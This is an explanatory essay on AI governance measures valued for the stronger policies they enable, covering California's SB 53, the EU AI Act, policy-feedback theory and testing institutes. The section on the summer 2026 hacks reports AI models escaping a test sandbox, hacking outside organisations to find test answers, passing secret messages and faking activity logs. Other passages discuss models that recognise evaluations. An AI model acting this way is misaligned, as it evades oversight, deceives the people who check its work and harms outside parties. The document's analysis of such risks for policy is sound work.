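# AI governance measures valued for the policies they make possible

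## What does it mean for one AI policy to make another possible?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and agreements people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence develops and who may use it. Some measures make AI safer as soon as they take effect. Others, such as a duty to disclose large training runs, do little alone, and people support them mainly because they may make a stronger policy possible later.

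A training run is the long computation that turns data into an AI model, and the number of arithmetic operations it uses roughly indicates how capable the model will be. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of expecting it to, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Developers reserve computing power well ahead, so the duty can apply before a run begins. It also covers open-source models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

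Notifying a government of a training run does not stop the run. Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, reviewed a list of light rules on AI and could not see what disclosure would accomplish by itself, but noted that a government wanting to restrict training would need disclosure first. For instance, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a global cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and an agency cannot enforce such a cap without knowing who is training what. Disclosure may not be the only way to find out, since the agency might learn the same thing by monitoring chips. The European notice does somewhat more, because models above the threshold also come under extra duties to assess and reduce risk, without which the Commission could do little with its list of models.

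A disclosure rule of this bare kind is an enabling measure, meaning a policy, institution or campaign whose main value is that it makes another policy more likely, earlier or better. The cap is the target policy, the later policy that would itself reduce the risk. A measure's direct effect is the risk reduction it would bring if no other policy followed from it. Its indirect value is the risk reduction it brings by changing the chance, timing or quality of a target policy. If the cap would have passed on the same day and in the same form without the disclosure rule, the rule has no indirect value, even though it came first.

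The idea predates these terms. In late 2022 Rethink Priorities, a think tank, surveyed 229 people with knowledge of AI governance and received 107 responses. It asked for each person's "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which humanity could manage very powerful AI and end up with good outcomes, and for their views on funding 53 possible "intermediate goals". An intermediate goal is anything more concrete than reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe but less concrete than a particular intervention, comparable to developing better malaria vaccines in global health. Enabling measures are a narrower class because they are valued for the policies they make possible, whereas a vaccine saves lives even if no legislation follows.

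### The risk, and the policies that cannot pass yet

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators need a more precise definition, and many base it on computing power. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines frontier models by what they can do and has no fixed compute threshold, as the law firm King & Spalding explains in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

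Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse, including loss of human control over AI. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the harm must come from a single incident, and the causes covered include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, crimes that an AI system commits autonomously, and loss of control. Many people who argue about enabling measures have far larger harms in mind, such as human extinction, which Dickens writes about.

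Many advocates think the policies that would most reduce this larger risk are out of reach for now. Dickens wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and expects this to require a great deal of political agreement. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that political will is lacking because most of the people who decide AI policy do not think the problem exists. By its author's count, 40 members of the U.S. Congress, about 7 percent, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), and roughly three push for safety even when doing so hurts them. Of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, 15 mention superintelligence.

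The same post cites a tentative estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Greenblatt put the risk at about 45 percent if the world continues with roughly today's level of effort, and at about 7 percent under a strong international agreement with real enforcement, but now expects a smaller reduction. The post's author runs an organisation that does the kind of advocacy the post recommends, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The counts of legislators and submissions are harder to discount, though they measure what people say in public, and some officials may be more worried than they let on.

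Dickens holds that the public already supports strong regulation and that politicians lag behind. The CeSIA post points out that AI hardly appears when pollsters ask people which issues matter most to them. Both can be true, since a voter may favour strict rules when asked but never choose a candidate on that basis. Advocates can argue for the strong policy anyway, which Dickens prefers at the margin, or work to change the conditions that keep it from passing.

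### Supposing that nothing follows

We can distinguish a measure's direct effect from its indirect value by asking how much it would still be worth if it never led to anything else, such as a later law, a treaty or a new agency.

Security rules for model weights would keep most of their value even if no further policy followed. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model, so a rule that keeps them from criminals directly prevents misuse. Part of the value is still indirect, because a leading company that does not fear theft by competitors is under less pressure to hurry and may agree more easily to slow down. But this test measures only the share of a rule's value that is direct, and a weak security rule would have mostly direct value and still not be worth much. Dickens doubts that rules with real force would count as light-touch, and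 thinks that even strict ones could not reliably keep out sophisticated thieves given the state of cybersecurity.

The more a tester may do about a bad result, the more of mandatory safety testing's value comes from the testing itself rather than from later policies it makes possible. Executive Order 14409, the White House's current framework, is voluntary: companies may hand over certain frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release. Warner's bill would make access mandatory but, as King & Spalding point out, the government could neither block a release nor compel a fix. If no further policy followed, the law's value would lie in whatever flaws the companies chose to fix. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further and would force the most powerful developers to submit models for government testing before release, according to Biometric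 Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Dickens sees only a small chance that tests would catch a catastrophic flaw in time, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Whistleblower protection is mostly indirect by this test, because it makes people safer only if an employee sees something dangerous and reports it, and somebody with power then acts. Even so, it can strengthen a rule that already exists. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) observes that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep the safety commitments that SB 53 makes binding, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, tips from insiders and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. Whistleblower protection therefore has some direct effect in California and would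 have less in a state with no such law to enforce, so the result of the test depends on which other laws are already in force.

Dickens lists eight light-touch measures, with the paths by which each might lower the risk of extinction.

| Measure | Path to lower risk | Dickens's view |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Less competitive pressure, so a pause is easier to agree on; slower development abroad, so more time for safety work | The closest thing to a free win |
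| A standards body for AI safety | Companies can adopt good practice more easily; a later law has an overseer ready and a clearer aim | Other countries could create something like Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Policymakers and the public see the dangers; results feed into later laws with shutdown requirements | Many safety advocates overrate them, but they are among the better light options |
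| Publication of safety frameworks | Companies must have a framework; outsiders can read it and press for improvements | A minor win, since most frontier companies publish one already |
| Advance disclosure of large training runs | Governments know about new runs; the next step is unclear | A prerequisite for limits on training, and harmless |
| Whistleblower protection | Insiders expose dangerous conduct, and political will for strong rules grows | A free win, probably a small one |
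| Incident reporting | Policymakers and the public learn about frightening incidents | Less promising than tests, because it relies on luck |
| Security rules against model theft | Competitors cannot copy the leader, so slowing down is easier; criminals cannot steal the model | Very good if feasible, but perhaps not light |

Every measure in the table except publishing safety frameworks gets at least part of its value from a later policy or agreement. Dickens briefly reviewed the research on whether such later policies tend to follow and found the evidence inconclusive.

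### From the measure to lower risk

A measure produces indirect value only if four steps succeed. The measure must take effect and change some condition, such as what officials know or who is willing to lobby. That change must then cause a target policy to pass, or to pass sooner or in a better form, and the target policy must lower the risk. The chances multiply, so if each step has a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, all four succeed one time in sixteen.

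In the United States, the first step in such a chain has already failed. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of AI systems that posed serious risks to share safety test results with the government before release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as Reuters reported in *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). Some of the order's reporting duties never became final rules. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on American hardware. It took comments but never finalized that rule or the reporting rule for frontier developers, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

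A measure can also take effect and change nothing. Dickens notes that incident reporting may not help because there may be no incident, nobody may detect it, or it may come too late. The strong law at the end of a chain of policies can also pass and then go unenforced. The CeSIA post cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs social media and other online platforms, as a law with hardly any strong enforcement, and suggests the EU's AI Act could be enforced just as weakly.

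### Policies that change politics

Political scientists studied the middle of this chain long before anyone applied it to AI. In a 1935 book on the American tariff, E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, developed this idea into a research programme on policy feedback, the ways existing policies reshape later politics.

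Pierson distinguishes two mechanisms. First, policies give people resources and incentives. After the US government made Civil War pensions more generous, veterans organised to demand more. In Sweden, unions administered the unemployment funds, which gave workers a reason to join, and the labour movement grew powerful. Second, people interpret policies, using them as cues to what the government is doing, where their own interests lie and whom to blame.

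Feedback can also produce opponents. Many American regulatory laws of the early 1970s applied across industries, and executives who had seen little in common began to organise together through bodies such as the Business Roundtable. A first AI law expected to build support for a second could also unite opponents, because a law on frontier models gives several very rich companies a shared grievance. Pierson doubted that any theory would tie a few types of policy to definite political outcomes, because a policy's effects depend on the institutions and parties around it.

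Pierson also suggested, in a footnote, that politicians who understand feedback may design policies to produce it. Policy sequencing does this deliberately, with governments adopting easier policies first to remove obstacles to harder ones. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) developed the concept for climate policy, using Germany and California as examples. *What stands in the way becomes the way*, written by one of the co-authors for Legal Planet, describes four kinds of obstacle. A strict policy may cost too much. It may hurt people with the power to resist it. The government may lack the capacity to run it, or too many bodies may hold a veto. A country may also hold back for fear that others will free-ride on its effort. AI policy has counterparts to all of these, and free-riding may be the most stubborn, since a country that restrains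 its own developers has to worry about rivals that do not. Sequencing starts with an obstacle and looks for a measure that removes it. A disclosure rule, for example, removes one obstacle to a compute cap by showing the government who is training what, but it does not reduce the fear of foreign rivals.

John Kingdon's 1984 study of the U.S. federal government explains the timing of policy change through three largely separate streams: attention to problems, the development of solutions, and the political motive and opportunity to act. Major change happens when all three meet in a short policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention can shift to a new problem overnight, but a serious solution takes years because specialists have to revise it until it is workable and enough people can accept it. Advocates therefore prepare solutions in advance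 and wait for a problem to attach them to, though most windows close before anyone uses them.

On this account, a draft law or a trained inspectorate can seem to do nothing for years and then matter a great deal in a single month. Evidence gathered early also matters, because Kingdon found that a shock may not hold attention for long unless it confirms an existing worry. The CeSIA post describes such a window in mid-2026, after the release of the AI model Fable 5, and criticizes policymakers for worrying about the wrong risks during it. The theory is better at explaining change after the fact than at forecasting it. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether such a flexible metaphor allows researchers to establish what caused what.

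### Five channels

Enabling measures change conditions through five channels, and a single measure may use several of them.

A measure works through information when officials or the public learn something that changes what they are willing to do. For example, PYMNTS reported that Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas presented the AI Incident Reporting Act as an early-warning mechanism for policymakers. The bill would give companies seven days to notify the Commerce Department of certain dangerous incidents. A confidential report to an agency may influence officials without affecting voters. Pierson, drawing on the political scientist Douglas Arnold, argues that voters react to a policy only if they can see some outcome and trace it to a government decision.

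One AI policy can make another possible by building capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, tools and legal powers that a government would need to run a stronger policy. For example, *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, recommends reporting rules partly so that governments gain practice in securely handling information about frontier systems.

Coalitions form when a measure gives some group a reason to support the next one. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, describe climate policies that built support for deeper emissions cuts while lowering the cost of clean technology. These policies also produced excessive profits for some beneficiaries and risked locking in poor choices. In AI policy, a coalition may begin with a proposal that lowers AI risk and also serves another group's purpose. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when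 governments aren't interested* recommends looking for such proposals, provided the second purpose is genuine.

A measure can also widen the range of policies that politicians are willing to discuss. In the mid-1990s, Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the best-known model of this range, now called the Overton window. The window contains the policies a politician can support in public without undue risk at the next election. Advocates hope for changes like the rise in the number of members of Congress who have talked openly about general AI or loss of control, from a handful in early 2023 to 40. But according to the Mackinac Center, politicians mostly follow the window and rarely shift it, because it moves with the norms and beliefs of the wider society. If that is right, a technical statute that few voters have heard of will not move it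 far. Dickens thinks that passing weak rules might make politicians more open to strong ones. That is a different and more modest claim, since legislators can grow used to regulating AI without any change in public opinion.

Of the ways one policy can make another possible, precedent needs the least persuasion. Once companies have operated under one government's rule, another government can copy the text. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the draft Great American AI Act, a federal proposal of June 2026, closely follows state laws in its requirements for developers' safety frameworks and has similar transparency and incident-reporting duties. A government that copies a rule can also copy its gaps. In 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that California's SB 53 was unfit to serve as a federal standard, partly because nobody systematically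 checks whether companies comply.

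## What can disclosure rules lead to?

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the clearest test so far of what disclosure duties can lead to, because it consists almost entirely of them. After vetoing a stronger bill, SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 puts their recommendations into practice. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the law as "much narrower than its predecessor". Americans for Responsible Innovation noted Newsom's remark that it "does a little, not enough".

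### What the California law requires

The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk and how it protects the model's weights. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and describing any role outside evaluators played.

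Other disclosures go to the state, not the public. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Outsiders have few other ways to learn about these risks, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it.

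The law also forbids developers to punish employees who report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed this group (Winshell 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). An engineer on a product team who noticed such a danger would probably not be covered. Older law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Employees outside the group therefore lack protection only when they report dangers that break no law, but SB 53 prohibits so little that this would include many dangers.

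SB 53 does not require outside testing, a minimum level of safety, or permission to train or release a model. It creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to a press release from the bill's author, California Senator Scott Wiener. A company whose framework tolerates large risks complies with the law as long as it follows the framework. If it does not, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

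New York's RAISE Act resembles the California law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the two as measures built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The EU's AI Act requires more. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also reduce risks, including loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. European officials can therefore object that a company has done too little about a danger, while Californian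 officials can usually object only that it has not done what it promised.

### From a report to a stronger rule

Suppose a developer in California finds that one of its models has escaped its controls. The developer decides whether the event meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. If it does, the developer reports it to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Journalists and voters cannot obtain the report, because the law exempts it from public-records requests. The law gives the office no power to make the developer change anything. The Attorney General can sue only over a violation, and having an incident is not a violation. A stronger rule would need a legislator who hears about the incident, finds it alarming and can assemble the votes.

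The other disclosures take different routes, and each tends to stall at a different step.

| Disclosure | Who can read it | What would be alarming | Who could act | Where it tends to stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anyone | Weak limits, or a limit the company has relaxed | Legislators; the Attorney General if the company breaks its own rules | Finding something alarming, because each company chooses its own terms |
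| Transparency report | Anyone | A dangerous capability, or a missing assessment | Legislators, customers, the Attorney General | Finding something alarming, because the company picks the tests |
| Summary of risks from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services and officials it informs | Signs that a company is losing control of its own models | The governor and legislators | Reaching readers, because the summaries are confidential |
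| Incident report | The same officials; the public sees only yearly totals | Serious harm or loss of control | The governor and legislators | Getting filed at all, because few events meet the definition |
| Whistleblower's report | The Attorney General, federal authorities or managers | A danger the company has hidden | The Attorney General and legislators | Getting made at all, because the law protects few employees |

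SB 53 counts four kinds of event as incidents. Three require that harm has already happened: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that does the same, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A serious near miss with no deception would not count, although near misses are what a legislator would most want to hear about early.

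### The hacks of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the models found unknown software flaws and used them with stolen passwords to look for the answers to a security test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet and attacked three outside organisations.

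SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), so the law did not require the most alarming disclosure of its first year. Nobody died or was injured. The faked logs bring the case close to the clause on deception, but that clause also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether that condition is met.

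In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI was under heavy criticism and may have had reasons for the request other than wanting regulation. It also asked little more than a week before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. Even so, the request makes it harder for other companies to call a stricter law unworkable. SB 53 helped bring this about, because California already had a statute to amend.

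The documents published under SB 53 have also let outsiders check companies against their commitments. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its Astra models. The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments, including for loss of control, that it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Supporters of disclosure expect it to work roughly this way, with private groups doing the checking that the state does not do. Enforcement is up to the Attorney General, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. State lawmakers told Mission Local that it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following the law.

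Companies have changed some of their documents. Anthropic published a framework written for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster and revealed further cases of models taking unexpected actions, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* (2026). OpenAI's announcement followed the hack and weeks of press attention, so the law may have had little to do with it.

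Nobody outside the state government knows how many incidents have been reported to California. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. By then, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department is not required to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which mattered most in 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of the law's implementation, how California handles such choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

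### Europe's first enforcement case

European law came closer to requiring the disclosures. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face hack, but no European rule required it to tell the public.

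Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably fell outside the reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. That exemption fits the unreleased model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was apparently already on sale. The Act is also unclear about how severe an incident must be. If Küsters is right, the rules don't cover the period when a developer knows least about what a new model will do.

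Other cases suggest that OpenAI read the duty narrowly. Independent security researchers revealed in September that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this either. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed a report but would not say when it arrived. That confirmation is stronger evidence than Euractiv's account, but it does not establish whether OpenAI filed the report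 without undue delay.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, restrict a model's access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It first used these powers that month (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026), sending requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

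The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after judging the documents they had voluntarily handed over insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which draws on a Euronews report. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. On 9 October, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

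On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission would say only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, even though the Act exempts research itself. Legal experts had already disputed that reading in October, and a formal investigation would at least force an answer on whether it holds.

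The disclosures led to much more action in Europe than in California because a European authority had the legal power to act on them. The AI Office had only 140 staff earlier in 2026, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. But it could reject the companies' documents and insist on better ones, which no Californian agency can do under SB 53. So far, the EU has enforced its existing law rather than passed a stricter one. Virkkunen has said that existing legislation can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). If the companies win on the research exemption, that position will be harder to defend, which will strengthen the case for amending the Act.

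### What the Toxics Release Inventory changed

Researchers have had decades to measure the effects of an older American disclosure rule. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress passed a law that required American manufacturers to report each year how much of some 300 toxic chemicals each plant released, but did not limit the releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory.

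James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures were published in June 1989. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. By the EPA's count, releases of the chemicals it tracked for the whole period from 1988 to 1999 fell by about 46 percent.

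Other pollution rules tightened during the same years, so disclosure can't be credited with the whole fall. The companies also supplied the numbers themselves, and many were estimates. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always appear in the readings.

Stricter rules followed. The early data put toxic air emissions at about 2.7 billion pounds a year, when the EPA had set standards for only seven hazardous air pollutants in two decades. In 1990 Congress listed 189 of them and ordered the agency to regulate their sources. The inventory gave supporters of that change a shocking figure and probably strengthened the law's section on toxic chemicals, but the law had other causes. Congress had been trying to revise the Clean Air Act for most of the 1980s, and acid rain was a larger part of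 the fight.

The inventory worked by publishing numbers that anyone could compare. Every plant reported the same chemicals in pounds, so a newspaper could rank the worst polluters in its state and a chief executive could see the company's name on the list. Under SB 53, each company writes its framework in its own terms, and the incident totals will not name the companies. Incident counts for each company, using one definition that included near misses, would be much more like the toxics data. But the companies that looked hardest for incidents might appear to be the most dangerous, a risk that the chemical figures also carried.

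### Reasons for doubt

Critics worry that companies will write empty frameworks to avoid being bound by them. SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because it enforces whatever they promise. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI had made a specific commitment, so a cautious lawyer might advise including fewer of them in the next framework. Companies must publish and explain changes to their frameworks, which may embarrass a company that weakens its commitments while competitors keep theirs, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. The objection seems largely right about frameworks, because companies choose what to put in them, but much weaker for incident reports, because the law sets their content.

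As Dickens mentioned, test results can be misleading because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human baseline 0.92, and models have become far more capable since then. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but good results in a transparency report are still weaker evidence than they look, and they could reassure a legislator who ought to be worried. Bad results keep most of their value as evidence, because a model has little reason to look more dangerous than it is. Incidents like the Hugging Face hack are even more persuasive, because the models broke into a real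 company, even though the hack began inside a test.

Disclosure can also become a reason to delay stricter rules. Once a reporting law is in force, opponents of those rules can reasonably ask to see what it produces first, and in California the first official totals arrive a year after the law took effect. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, partly because the companies control much of the information. They still want rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure rules, to come first, and they see little excuse for delaying them. This order is persuasive as long as nobody treats the evidence as a condition for every later step. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two or three years has less reason to accept it, because a year of collecting reports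 and another of arguing about them could use up most of the time left for a stronger law.

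## Why build institutions and tools before there is agreement to use them?

The main reason to build institutions early is that time is short, which is also why some people are impatient with disclosure rules. A frightened legislature can pass a law in a week, but recruiting a team of model testers or installing monitoring equipment in data centres on several continents takes longer. A law that depends on such testers or equipment will have little effect until they are in place.

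### Radical optionality

The fullest statement of this argument is *Radical Optionality*, which Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI published in April 2026. It assumes that there is a real chance AI will transform the world within ten years at least as much as farming or industry did, and that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. It also assumes that governments will have to oversee this AI somehow, because of its military uses, and that they need years to build the capacity to do so well. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now but spare almost no money, effort or political capital in preparing.

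They would extend California-style disclosure duties to the whole country and also require confidential reports to a federal agency. Auditors would then check whether a company's safety plan is good enough and whether the company follows it. Agencies would pay specialists more and could keep a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency. The government would also write security standards for AI developers and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts, as the Department of Defense does with its cybersecurity rules.

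The essay also recommends leaving some decisions out of statutes. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, California would have needed another bill to change the threshold, whereas a regulator could have revised it much sooner.

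Winter and Bullock assert the long lead times more than they demonstrate them, though they give some support by noting that AI companies can pay orders of magnitude more than governments and that federal recruitment is slow. They also argue from expected value that, given the stakes, a measure would be worth its cost even with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing. That may be true of the money spent, but the same argument would justify nearly any harmless measure, so it can't help a government choose among them. Political capital is scarcer than money, and a senator who uses a year getting a testing institute funded has less of it left for a law on liability.

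### An off switch for a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask for much of the same capacity because they expect to need it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think human extinction is likely if companies soon build AI far more capable than people. They want the world to halt frontier development, possibly for decades. Since too few governments agree, they propose first building an "off switch", the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments stop dangerous AI work everywhere if they decided to.

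A halt might begin with an emergency, such as a model that has copied itself out of its developer's control. After dealing with it, governments would impose a pause of months or years. The United States might pause alone at first if its companies were far enough ahead, and use the time to negotiate with China and develop ways to check compliance. A moratorium lasting years or decades would follow. Much of this still has to be designed. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, including whether an American president could stop AI development tomorrow and which parts of an off switch must exist long in advance.

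People in both camps could support the same testing institute, reporting duties and protection for model weights, but they disagree about emergency powers. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out any radical expansion of laws like the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry, because a government could use such powers to entrench itself or punish its opponents. Barnett and Scher need an authority that can order a data centre to shut down, and hope that having several countries control it together would limit abuse. They have largely decided what should be done and are waiting for others to agree. Winter and Bullock want governments to be able to decide later, and think a treaty against frontier development would be bad policy and has no realistic chance of being adopted soon.

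### The American testing body

The United States began building such an institution on a small scale in October 2023, when the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute alongside the executive order that Trump later revoked. The administration placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), partly for that agency's non-partisan reputation, according to EA Crux Project's *US AISI*. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. The institute and its British counterpart published their first joint test, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024,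 about thirteen months after the institute was announced, even with a supportive president and willing companies.

The institute continued to operate after the order ended. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept its work on testing and took on guarding against what the Commerce Department called "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

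In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and alarmed officials. Winter and Bullock observe that releasing such a capable model to everyone without warning would probably have been legal. CAISI was in poor shape to respond. That same month the government removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, Burns's former employer. Still, in early May CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

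Later in May, Trump abandoned a draft order that would have asked companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before release. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, cut the period to 30 days (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models are covered, using classified tests of how well the models can attack and defend computer systems. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives NIST's director a consulting role and does not mention CAISI.

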